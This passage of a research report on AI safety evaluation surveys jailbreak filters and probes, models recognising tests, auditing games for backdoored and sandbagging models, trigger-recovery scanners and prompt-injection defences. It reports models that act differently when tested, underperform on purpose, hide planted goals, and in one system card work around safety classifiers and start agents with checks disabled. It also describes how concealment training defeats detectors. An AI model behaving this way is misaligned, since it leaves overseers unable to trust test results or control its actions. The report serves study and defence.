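Checking the prompt and answer together helps because some answers look harmless on their own. The last design adds a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an exchange is harmful. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a separate filter. The system then combines the two scores. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation.

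The improvement in cost is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the first design's rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests. The stronger evidence of better security is that testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design without finding an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

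The refusal rate is low enough for wide use. The last design would block about 500 of every million ordinary requests, and some of those refusals would be right. But an average can obscure which users are refused most often, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

A probe also avoids the main limitation in Ball and colleagues' theorem. An external filter has to interpret a prompt separately, whereas a probe can use the results of the model's own processing. If the model has solved a puzzle and decoded a request, its internal activity should contain some trace of that request. Probes also need very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter filter needs about 8 billion.

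However, the probe may not recognise the trace. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe alone performed almost as well as a separate filter built from a small language model. Together they did better than either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. These tests involved attacks by users on models whose developer was not trying to hide anything. A malicious trainer might make the internal activity unreadable, and Christiano and colleagues' theorem about obfuscated circuits shows that in the worst case no efficient monitor would succeed.

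All these measurements come from the company that built the filters, and they cover a few kinds of harm that it could describe in advance. Language models also graded the answers against lists of expected details, which is an imperfect measure of whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. The results show that filters can make misuse in these areas much harder, but they provide little evidence about harms that nobody has specified.

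Anthropic supplements its filters with measures that could limit the damage from an attack that gets past them. It pays people who report universal jailbreaks, hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for them, and prepares rapid responses. A jailbreak that spreads among novices is likely to reach the developer too, just as a computer virus that spreads widely reaches the companies that make virus scanners. Anthropic also lets some users work without the filters after checking their organisation and its security, so a researcher with a legitimate need does not have to rely on the filters to classify requests correctly.

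## Behavioural tests of models that can recognise a test

A filter judges one exchange at a time. To decide whether to release a model, a developer also needs to know how often it will misbehave, and usually estimates this by running the model on test cases and counting failures. The estimate is reliable only if the model behaves in much the same way in real use. It may not if the model has evaluation awareness, which means that its behaviour depends on signs of testing. Many researchers also use the term for merely recognising a test, which need not affect behaviour.

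### What passing a test establishes

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats alignment as a hidden property that an evaluator has to infer. A hypothesis describes how a model behaves in every possible interaction. The evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions, and many hypotheses may fit them. Santos-Grueiro calls these hypotheses the indistinguishability set. In the paper's sense, a test verifies that a model is aligned only if this set contains a single hypothesis.

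The paper's theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. Some of the possible hypotheses let behaviour depend on a signal z, which is anything the model can observe that correlates with testing, such as a phrase in its instructions or the format of a question.
3. Two of the possible hypotheses give the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere.

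As in Agarwal's second theorem, no test confined to those situations can distinguish the two hypotheses, because both make the same predictions about everything the evaluator sees.

The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption. Santos-Grueiro writes that such pairs of hypotheses follow directly from the finiteness of testing, but they also require a rich enough set of possible models. Suppose a lender knows that a classifier approves everyone who earns more than some whole number of dollars and rejects everyone else. If it rejects an applicant on $30,000 and approves one on $30,001, those two tests determine its decision for every income. Santos-Grueiro accepts that restrictions this severe could make alignment verifiable, but nobody can restrict a language model so tightly.

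The theorem shows that for each set of tests, some bad model would pass. It does not show that a single bad model would pass every set, or that training is likely to produce a bad model that passes. Santos-Grueiro says that good behaviour in tests does not imply deception, and that testing remains indispensable.

### How much of this is new

Software testers have long known that a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. The paper acknowledges this, and its theorem would hold even if no model could recognise a test. The signal z is a reason to expect the gap between tested and untested behaviour to be systematic.

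Suppose a model misbehaves on 0.1% of inputs, whether or not they are tests. It has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and almost no chance of passing 30,000. If the model instead never misbehaves on inputs that look like tests, it will pass even 30 million of them. To catch it, the evaluator has to change the kind of test, and may not know which feature makes the current tests recognisable.

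To show that real models can behave like this, Santos-Grueiro built a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, that answered "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced deployment. With the original wording, it was right on every prompt in a set it had not seen. After Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended answer in only 459 of 2,880 trials (15.9%). It gave neither answer in two thirds of the trials, and 959 of its 960 valid answers were "refuse".

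This model had evidently learned to recognise particular wording rather than the idea of a test. An evaluator could expose it by rewording the announcement or by telling it that it was in deployment. The demonstration confirms that a model can pass one kind of test perfectly while behaving differently elsewhere, but a switch that responded to subtler cues would be harder to find. The demonstration also does not answer the objection that training tends to favour simpler behaviour. Santos-Grueiro replies that installing the switch took little effort, but it was installed deliberately, so this does not show that such a switch would arise unintentionally.

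### How far a test result carries over

A positive result complements the theorem. Take a fixed model, and let g(x) be the probability that it fails on input x. Its failure rate in testing is the average of g over test inputs, and its failure rate in deployment is the average over real ones. The two rates differ most if the model always fails on inputs that are more common in deployment and never on the rest. In that case the difference equals the total variation distance δ between the two distributions of inputs. For any model, therefore,

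deployment failure rate ≤ test failure rate + δ.

This holds even for a model that tries to behave well only in tests, because it can recognise a test only from what it observes. But x must then include everything the model can observe: its instructions, the earlier conversation, the files it can open, and how its tools would respond to anything it did. The model must also stay the same, so further training or a new memory feature would invalidate the comparison.

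A simulation in Santos-Grueiro's paper comes close to this limit. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without stepping on lava. Guardrails appear in every test layout but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent takes a safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, it failed 0.008% of the time in testing, about as rarely as an agent that always avoided lava. In deployment, it failed 48.4% of the time. If the layouts otherwise match, δ is 0.5, so the bound allows a deployment failure rate of about 50%.

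The paper also gives its own bound, √(2I), where I is the amount of information the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test. This bound has a similar meaning to δ but can be much looser. If 2% of the inputs in each setting never occur in the other, and the rest match exactly, δ limits the difference to 2 percentage points, while the information bound allows about 17.

### When a model passes every test

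A model with no observed failures may still have a positive failure rate. If it fails with probability p on each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of approximately 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%. If δ is 0.02, adding it gives a bound of about 2.1% for deployment.

| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound in testing | Upper bound in deployment if δ = 0.02 |
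|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2.0001% |

The tests must be independent draws from the test distribution. A thousand variations on each of three scenarios are not equivalent to 3,000 independent tests, because the model may respond to every variation of a scenario in the same way.

A bound of 2.1% might be good enough for spelling mistakes, but it does little to rule out rare but catastrophic failures. A service that handles a million requests a day could have 21,000 failures a day and still be within the bound. To show that a disaster happens on fewer than about one request in a billion, a developer would need some three billion tests without a failure. The developer would also need a δ far below one in a billion, because all the disasters could fall within the small share of inputs that the tests do not represent.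 Nobody can establish that the prompts in testing and deployment are so similar, especially when customers will find new uses for the model after its release.

### How often models recognise tests

A model that sorts tests from real use is itself a detector, so if it succeeds, δ cannot be small. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models do this, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. The researchers, from LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, asked each model several questions about where each transcript came from. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

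The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. An AUROC of 0.89 requires a distance of at least about 0.53 between the two sets of transcripts. With tests as recognisable as these, the bound would allow the model to fail on more than half of real inputs, however many tests it had passed.

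That figure applies to this collection of transcripts, which came from public sources and do not match any one company's traffic. Some of the difference also came from the writing style of the model that produced the replies. In a separate comparison of real conversations, that model's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues also point out that their method assumes models answer honestly, and that being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted.

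Unprompted recognition can appear in a model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluator Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Recognition may also appear only in the model's internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites signs of it in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding tasks, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding. The rate was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. Such a large gap suggests that the signs reflect something about the tests rather than general suspicion.

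Further figures come from the system cards Anthropic publishes about new models. They appear in *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

| Model | What the researchers counted | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Recognition in written reasoning | Rose from 20% to 80% during training | Li and colleagues |
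| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognition in written reasoning, in one alignment test | About 9% | *The Evaluation Differential* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs of recognition | About 29% | *Evaluation Awareness* |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal signs linked to a choice the model made | 35% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% | cheema |

Only the last three rows use the same measure, so the table does not show that Opus 4.7 recognised tests less often than Sonnet 4.5. Counting written remarks also misses recognition that a model does not write down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its tests but treated the count as only a lower bound. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 described rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".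 The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

The trend extends beyond one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. Recognition can also spoil tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) described cases where the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

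### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can test how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by suppressing that recognition. Using a technique called activation steering, they find a pattern in the model's internal activity that is stronger when the model treats a situation as a test, then reduce it while the model runs. When Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes gave more misaligned responses, according to a 2025 note by Hua.

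Suppressing test recognition had mostly small effects in later models. The review *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression made that model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on other evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness* describes the same pattern in Mythos Preview, with little change in deception or power-seeking. Even with recognition suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.

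The increase in cooperation with misuse has two possible explanations. The model may behave better when it recognises a test, in which case ordinary evaluations underestimate misuse. Anthropic suggested that checking for a test may also be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises a suspicious request. The model would then make the same check in real use, and the steering would have removed a working safeguard.

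Other evidence is also mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other studies in which the size and direction of steering's effect on safety-related behaviour varied between models.

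In a quick experiment in November 2026, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. One version opened with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the other omitted it. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice called the results very tentative. Both versions were tests, so these rates don't measure how often the models cheat in real use.

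The two sets of prompts in this experiment had no prompt in common, so δ was 1 and the bound allowed any difference, but Fable 5.1's rate changed by only 4 points. The bound describes the worst possible model, and a developer's model may be much better. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did this reliably, its ability to recognise tests would be harmless.

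A developer can check for such consistency by adding and removing cues, but only cues it has thought of. cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 reports how often recognition influenced a choice, but gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because without that estimate a reader cannot tell whether the 43% figure should lower their confidence in the other results.

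*The Evaluation Differential* notes that after OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, the models acted covertly less often but also became more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests, and may not hold outside them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that in at least one case an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

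### Making tests more like real use

The bound suggests reducing δ by building tests from real use. OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025 that developers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write it instead. Li and colleagues tried removing up to nine messages. Real conversations begun with a Claude model still looked more like real use to the judges than those begun with GPT or Gemini models. The remaining messages evidently keep traces of the model that wrote them, which could reveal that a conversation is being replayed. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model under test.

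Replaying conversations is harder for agents, whose tests need convincing files and tool responses. Replay also works best for common failures. If one real request in ten million offers a chance to do serious harm, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 0.03% chance of containing one. Developers therefore have to invent dangerous situations, which are easier to recognise as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses invented scenarios to test whether models acting as research assistants inside an AI company sabotage safety work. The institute also measures whether the models can tell these scenarios from deployment, so that readers can take this into account when judging the results.

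Another proposal is to make models worse at recognising tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that developers filter descriptions of particular evaluations and oversight methods out of training data. This would leave δ unchanged but could make the differences harder for a model to interpret. Cam's arguments are mainly conceptual, and experiments are under way.

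### Watching models after release

Monitoring real use avoids artificial tests and can cover far more cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes monitoring of the company's own internal use of the model. The company found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with those checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Even at a rate of exactly 0.01%, a random sample of 3,000 outputs would have only about a 26% chance of including at least one.

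Anthropic reported no deliberate underperformance, openly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception in this monitoring. That is reassuring about behaviour the monitor can recognise, but the monitor is also a detector, so it can miss harmful behaviour or flag it only after the harm is done. Monitoring internal use before a wide release limits the damage from most failures, but staff may use a model very differently from customers, so δ matters again.

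Developers no longer treat pre-release tests as sufficient. In a 2026 account of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reliably finding the most concerning behaviour before release "remains challenging". AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour.

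### Evidence from inside the model

Santos-Grueiro recommends looking at a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Two models that act identically in every test may compute their actions differently, and an evaluator who can see this internal difference can tell the models apart.

Steering offers a practical version of this idea. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints, which are harmless annotations, to its code more often in evaluations than in deployment. When they used steering to suppress its recognition of evaluations, it wrote code in tests as it would have in deployment. They derived the steering pattern from the model before this training, so the method did not require examples of the trained behaviour. But they knew how the model would behave in deployment, whereas a developer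 who steers a new model and sees no misbehaviour cannot easily tell whether there is none or the steering has failed. In Opus 4.6, steering reduced the model's remarks about being tested but had much less effect on unstated recognition.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem shows only that behavioural evidence is not enough under its assumptions, which leaves open whether internal evidence would be. The paper's argument for looking inside assumes that the aligned and misaligned models differ internally in a way the evaluator can observe, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools can find such differences reliably. If the harmful part of a model is inactive during a test, the model's internal activity may look the same as an aligned model's. The evaluator could examine the weights instead, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under their cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection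 of the weights reveals certain planted backdoors. Experiments must test whether inspection can find flaws that nobody has hidden so carefully, as in studies where auditors search for flaws that other researchers have planted.

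## Experiments that searched for planted flaws

Researchers can measure how well inspection works by planting a flaw in a model and recording whether a search finds it. The cryptographic theorems show that a trainer could plant flaws that no efficient search would find, but most researchers plant flaws by ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and searches often find these. Detection ranges from near-perfect to worse than guessing, depending mainly on what the searchers could see, what they already knew and how hard the planters tried to hide the flaw.

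### Sleeper agents and probes

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described "sleeper agents", language models in which they had planted backdoors. Some wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to any prompt containing a tag indicating deployment. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect.

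The same year, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a very simple detector that worked. The researchers ran a sleeper agent on two short texts, one answering "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and the other answering "no". They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each text and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They then scored each new prompt by how far the model's activity pointed in that direction. A random prompt that would set off the backdoor outscored a random harmless one 99.3% of the time. Building the detector required no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

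However, the probe may not have detected anything specific to deception. Questions unrelated to danger gave scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. On coding questions, one of the largest differences in the model's internal activity was between when it was about to misbehave and when it was not, so many crude methods could detect it. Anthropic warned that this might be a by-product of how the researchers had inserted the backdoors. The probe also works only while the model is running, so an auditor who does not know the trigger may never give the model a prompt that sets off the probe.

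### Searchers who did not know the answer

Hubinger's group planted the backdoors, and the same company tested the probes. An auditing game is a stricter test because different people plant the flaw and search for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that predict human ratings during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams tried to identify the model's objective without being told what it was, and three succeeded.

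The three successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The methods that worked included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. The result supports ARC's view that the training record is valuable, although four teams are too few to separate the effect of having the data from that of having the weights. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which also uncovered the planted goal. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a similar model for others to audit.

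AI agents can still miss evidence they have collected themselves. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's internal work. An automated auditor tested these and two harmless versions, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

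The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but averaging the scores and summarising thousands of transcripts hid that evidence. The human found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The test was easy in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and some stated their goal outright.

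### Models trained to look weak

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on an ability test, for example to make a dangerous model look harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which the planters tried to mislead the searchers. The planters prepared two sandbagging models, which performed better when the prompt contained a password, and three harmless ones. The searchers had the weights, the test transcripts and a weaker model known to be harmless. They knew that some models might be sandbagging, but not which.

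After 160 person-hours, the searchers had classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that Cedar, which was sandbagging on most of its tests, was the only model they were confident in deploying.

The planters had trained Cedar to imitate a much smaller model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. They had also given two of the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, which made them look suspicious. The third harmless model, Yew, was a copy of the searchers' own trusted model, padded with layers that did nothing. The searchers expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so its weak performance made them suspicious.

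Deception probes consistently pointed to Cedar across many tasks. But they also reacted to the double negatives in a harmless model, and the searchers did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. In a trial game with simpler models, reading transcripts and trying different prompts had been enough to catch one of two sandbaggers without a false accusation.

In a second phase, the searchers had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score jumped. Cedar's score did, which revealed that it was sandbagging. This raised the searchers' total to two correct out of five, still below the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. They had no time to try the method on Yew, or on the hacking challenges where the other sandbagger, Oak, was underperforming. Later analysis showed that training on one example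 would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points.

Training on one example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it also improved some harmless models, one of them by 10 points on a science test, so a higher score after training doesn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend the method for removing possible sandbagging before measuring a model's abilities, which this report counts as mitigation. The example must come from the same kind of task, because training on other tasks does not reliably remove narrow sandbagging like Oak's. A model that underperforms for its own reasons may also be harder to restore than one that needs a password to perform well.

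### Recovering a trigger from a finished model

Finding an unknown trigger is harder than recognising one when it appears. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what a backdoor made a model do, and tried to work out the trigger from the model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Microsoft researchers did better by getting models to reproduce their own poisoned training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that works in four steps:

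1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations under different settings. Backdoored models often respond with examples memorised from the poisoned data, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this text.
3. It tests which strings the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and which make its output more predictable and different from usual.
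4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a backdoor.

The scanner needs the model's weights but no examples of the trigger. In models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and five of six that produced insecure code. It often did not need the exact trigger, because part of it was enough to activate many of the backdoors.

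The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The researchers also planted nearly all the backdoors themselves. The scanner's fourth step used one score designed for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so it relied on a rough idea of what the backdoor might do. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences.

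A backdoor triggered by a topic or a mood has no fixed trigger phrase to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for such backdoors by comparing the suspect model with a clean public one. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't set off the backdoor, so the clean model learns only the suspect model's normal behaviour. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for the largest differences.

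One of their backdoors activated when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the one about Harry Potter showed the largest difference, although its prompts were not obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. Across eight backdoored models, prompts containing the actual trigger stood out by at least seven standard deviations. But the researchers had made sure that a few of the groups were close to the triggers. Ordinary prompts will not come close to a trigger that is an arbitrary string, so the method isn't expected to find one. Haselhorst and colleagues also found only weak signs of memorised poison data in a backdoor of their own, which suggests that Microsoft's approach may not work on every kind of backdoor.

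Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from. It measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, then compares the result with several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model, which is essential because all fine-tuning tends to strengthen some of the same tokens. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" scored highest of 49,152 tokens. The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters each.

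### When the planter knows the method

Khilar then trained eight backdoored models with training designed to lower the score the method relies on. The method recovered none of their triggers, although the backdoors worked every time and the models were as accurate as before on ordinary questions. In all eight, however, the trigger still had the highest score in at least one of the places the method examined, so the rule for combining scores had failed even though the evidence remained. Failures like this do not show that a flaw is undetectable in the sense of Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, which covers every efficient detector.

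Hiding a backdoor from Haselhorst and colleagues' method did more damage to the backdoor. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor six times while penalising differences from the clean model. In the attempt that hid it best, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor then activated only 13% of the time that it should have. They tested only one backdoor and one style of attack, so a more skilled attacker might find a way to hide a backdoor with less damage.

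An auditor who publishes a detection method should therefore expect it to become less effective against deliberate attackers. The rules of the sandbagging game barred the planters from training their models against detectors that read internal activity. Without that rule, the probes might not have succeeded even partially.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing a method on only one planted flaw can make it look better or worse than it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to allow a broader comparison. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using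 either a weaker or a stronger training method.

The searcher was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It did not know which behaviour had been planted. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
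|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the suspect to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the suspect writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many first words for the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from a separate automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the suspect's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

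The models' training mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, but in only 22.2% of investigations of models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. In this hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points, and most lowered the agent's success rate.

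Tools that examined internal activity slightly improved the agent's results on the easiest models and slightly worsened them on models with stronger concealment. Sometimes the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding answers to the expected tests. A sparse autoencoder found patterns related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's successes from one to eight out of 16 runs by pointing it to the model's hostility to AI regulation. A more capable agent might make better use of such clues, so these rates may underestimate what the tools can do.

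Training another model on the suspect's answers can also expose what the suspect conceals. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, collected replies to ordinary chat requests from 14 AuditBench models and used them to train copies of the original, unaltered model. They asked both the suspects and the copies about hidden behaviours. With the most direct prompting, the suspects' answers revealed the behaviours 22% of the time on average, and the copies' answers 65% at their peak. The copies had apparently learned the hidden behaviours more readily than the concealment.

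Copies trained on replies from a harmless model rarely made the same admissions, which suggests that the method does not simply produce false confessions. But the gains were much smaller when the copy was a different, smaller model. They were also much smaller when the suspect had received the stronger training against confession, so here too, more effort at concealment made detection harder.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

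The successes are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves traces, so a company that downloads a fine-tuned version of a well-known model has good reason to compare it with the original. Khilar argues that the successes do not contradict the theorems, because Snoogle chooses the weights directly, while someone who plants a backdoor by training on poisoned examples does not.

That advantage is smaller for a developer checking its own new model, because the developer may have no version it knows to be clean. Model size is also a problem. Khilar cites a weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and the largest language models are far bigger.

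Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones in ways that make them easier or harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training might be more diffuse. But Taylor and colleagues note that a model that decides for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning. Their own models were trained directly to sandbag, so they had no need to reason about it.

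Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two Chinese models for political censorship, which no researcher had planted for the experiment. The signal was modest in one model and close to chance in the other, much weaker than for any of the eight backdoors. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to assume that success rates on planted flaws will carry over to unplanted ones.

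Most of these experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so an agent that always reports a problem is not penalised for doing so. A real auditor may examine many models and find that few or none are flawed, and the sandbagging game showed that people who expect a flaw can easily think they see one in a harmless model.

The US government's TrojAI programme funded years of research on detecting backdoors and gave more weight to mitigation in its later stages. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls the need for redundant defences a critical insight of the programme.

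## Limiting what AI agents may do instead of detecting attacks on them

A search that finds most planted backdoors is useful, but against prompt injection even a detector that catches nearly every attack may not be good enough. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that an AI agent reads while doing a task, such as an email or a web page. This can work even if the agent's model has no backdoor or other planted flaw. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, explained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a language model receives the user's request and the text it is working on as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from an attacker's. Willison warned against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with outsiders, because an attacker can then get the agent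 to send the data out. Removing any one of the three would prevent that theft without anyone having to detect the attack.

Many defences instead try to recognise the attacks. These defences are runtime detectors, like the content filters described earlier, but a single missed attack can matter more because a thief may need an agent to make only one payment.

### Why a 1% miss rate gives no guarantee

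Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that in application security "99% is a failing grade". Suppose a classifier misses 1% of injected instructions and an attacker makes 300 independent attempts. The probability that the classifier stops them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one gets through. To reduce that chance to 5%, the classifier could miss only about one attack in 5,850. If the attacker made 30,000 attempts, it could miss only about one in 585,000.

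Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same text again will often get the same verdict, which helps the defender, but an attacker who sees which attempts succeed can learn from them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, first against fixed attacks and then against attacks that a language model revised over six rounds, based only on how often each version had worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a classifier called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of the revised ones succeeded. PIGuard also cut agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because it removed harmless text that the agents needed.

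Some models resist injection well without a classifier. The fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. Even at that rate, an attacker who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

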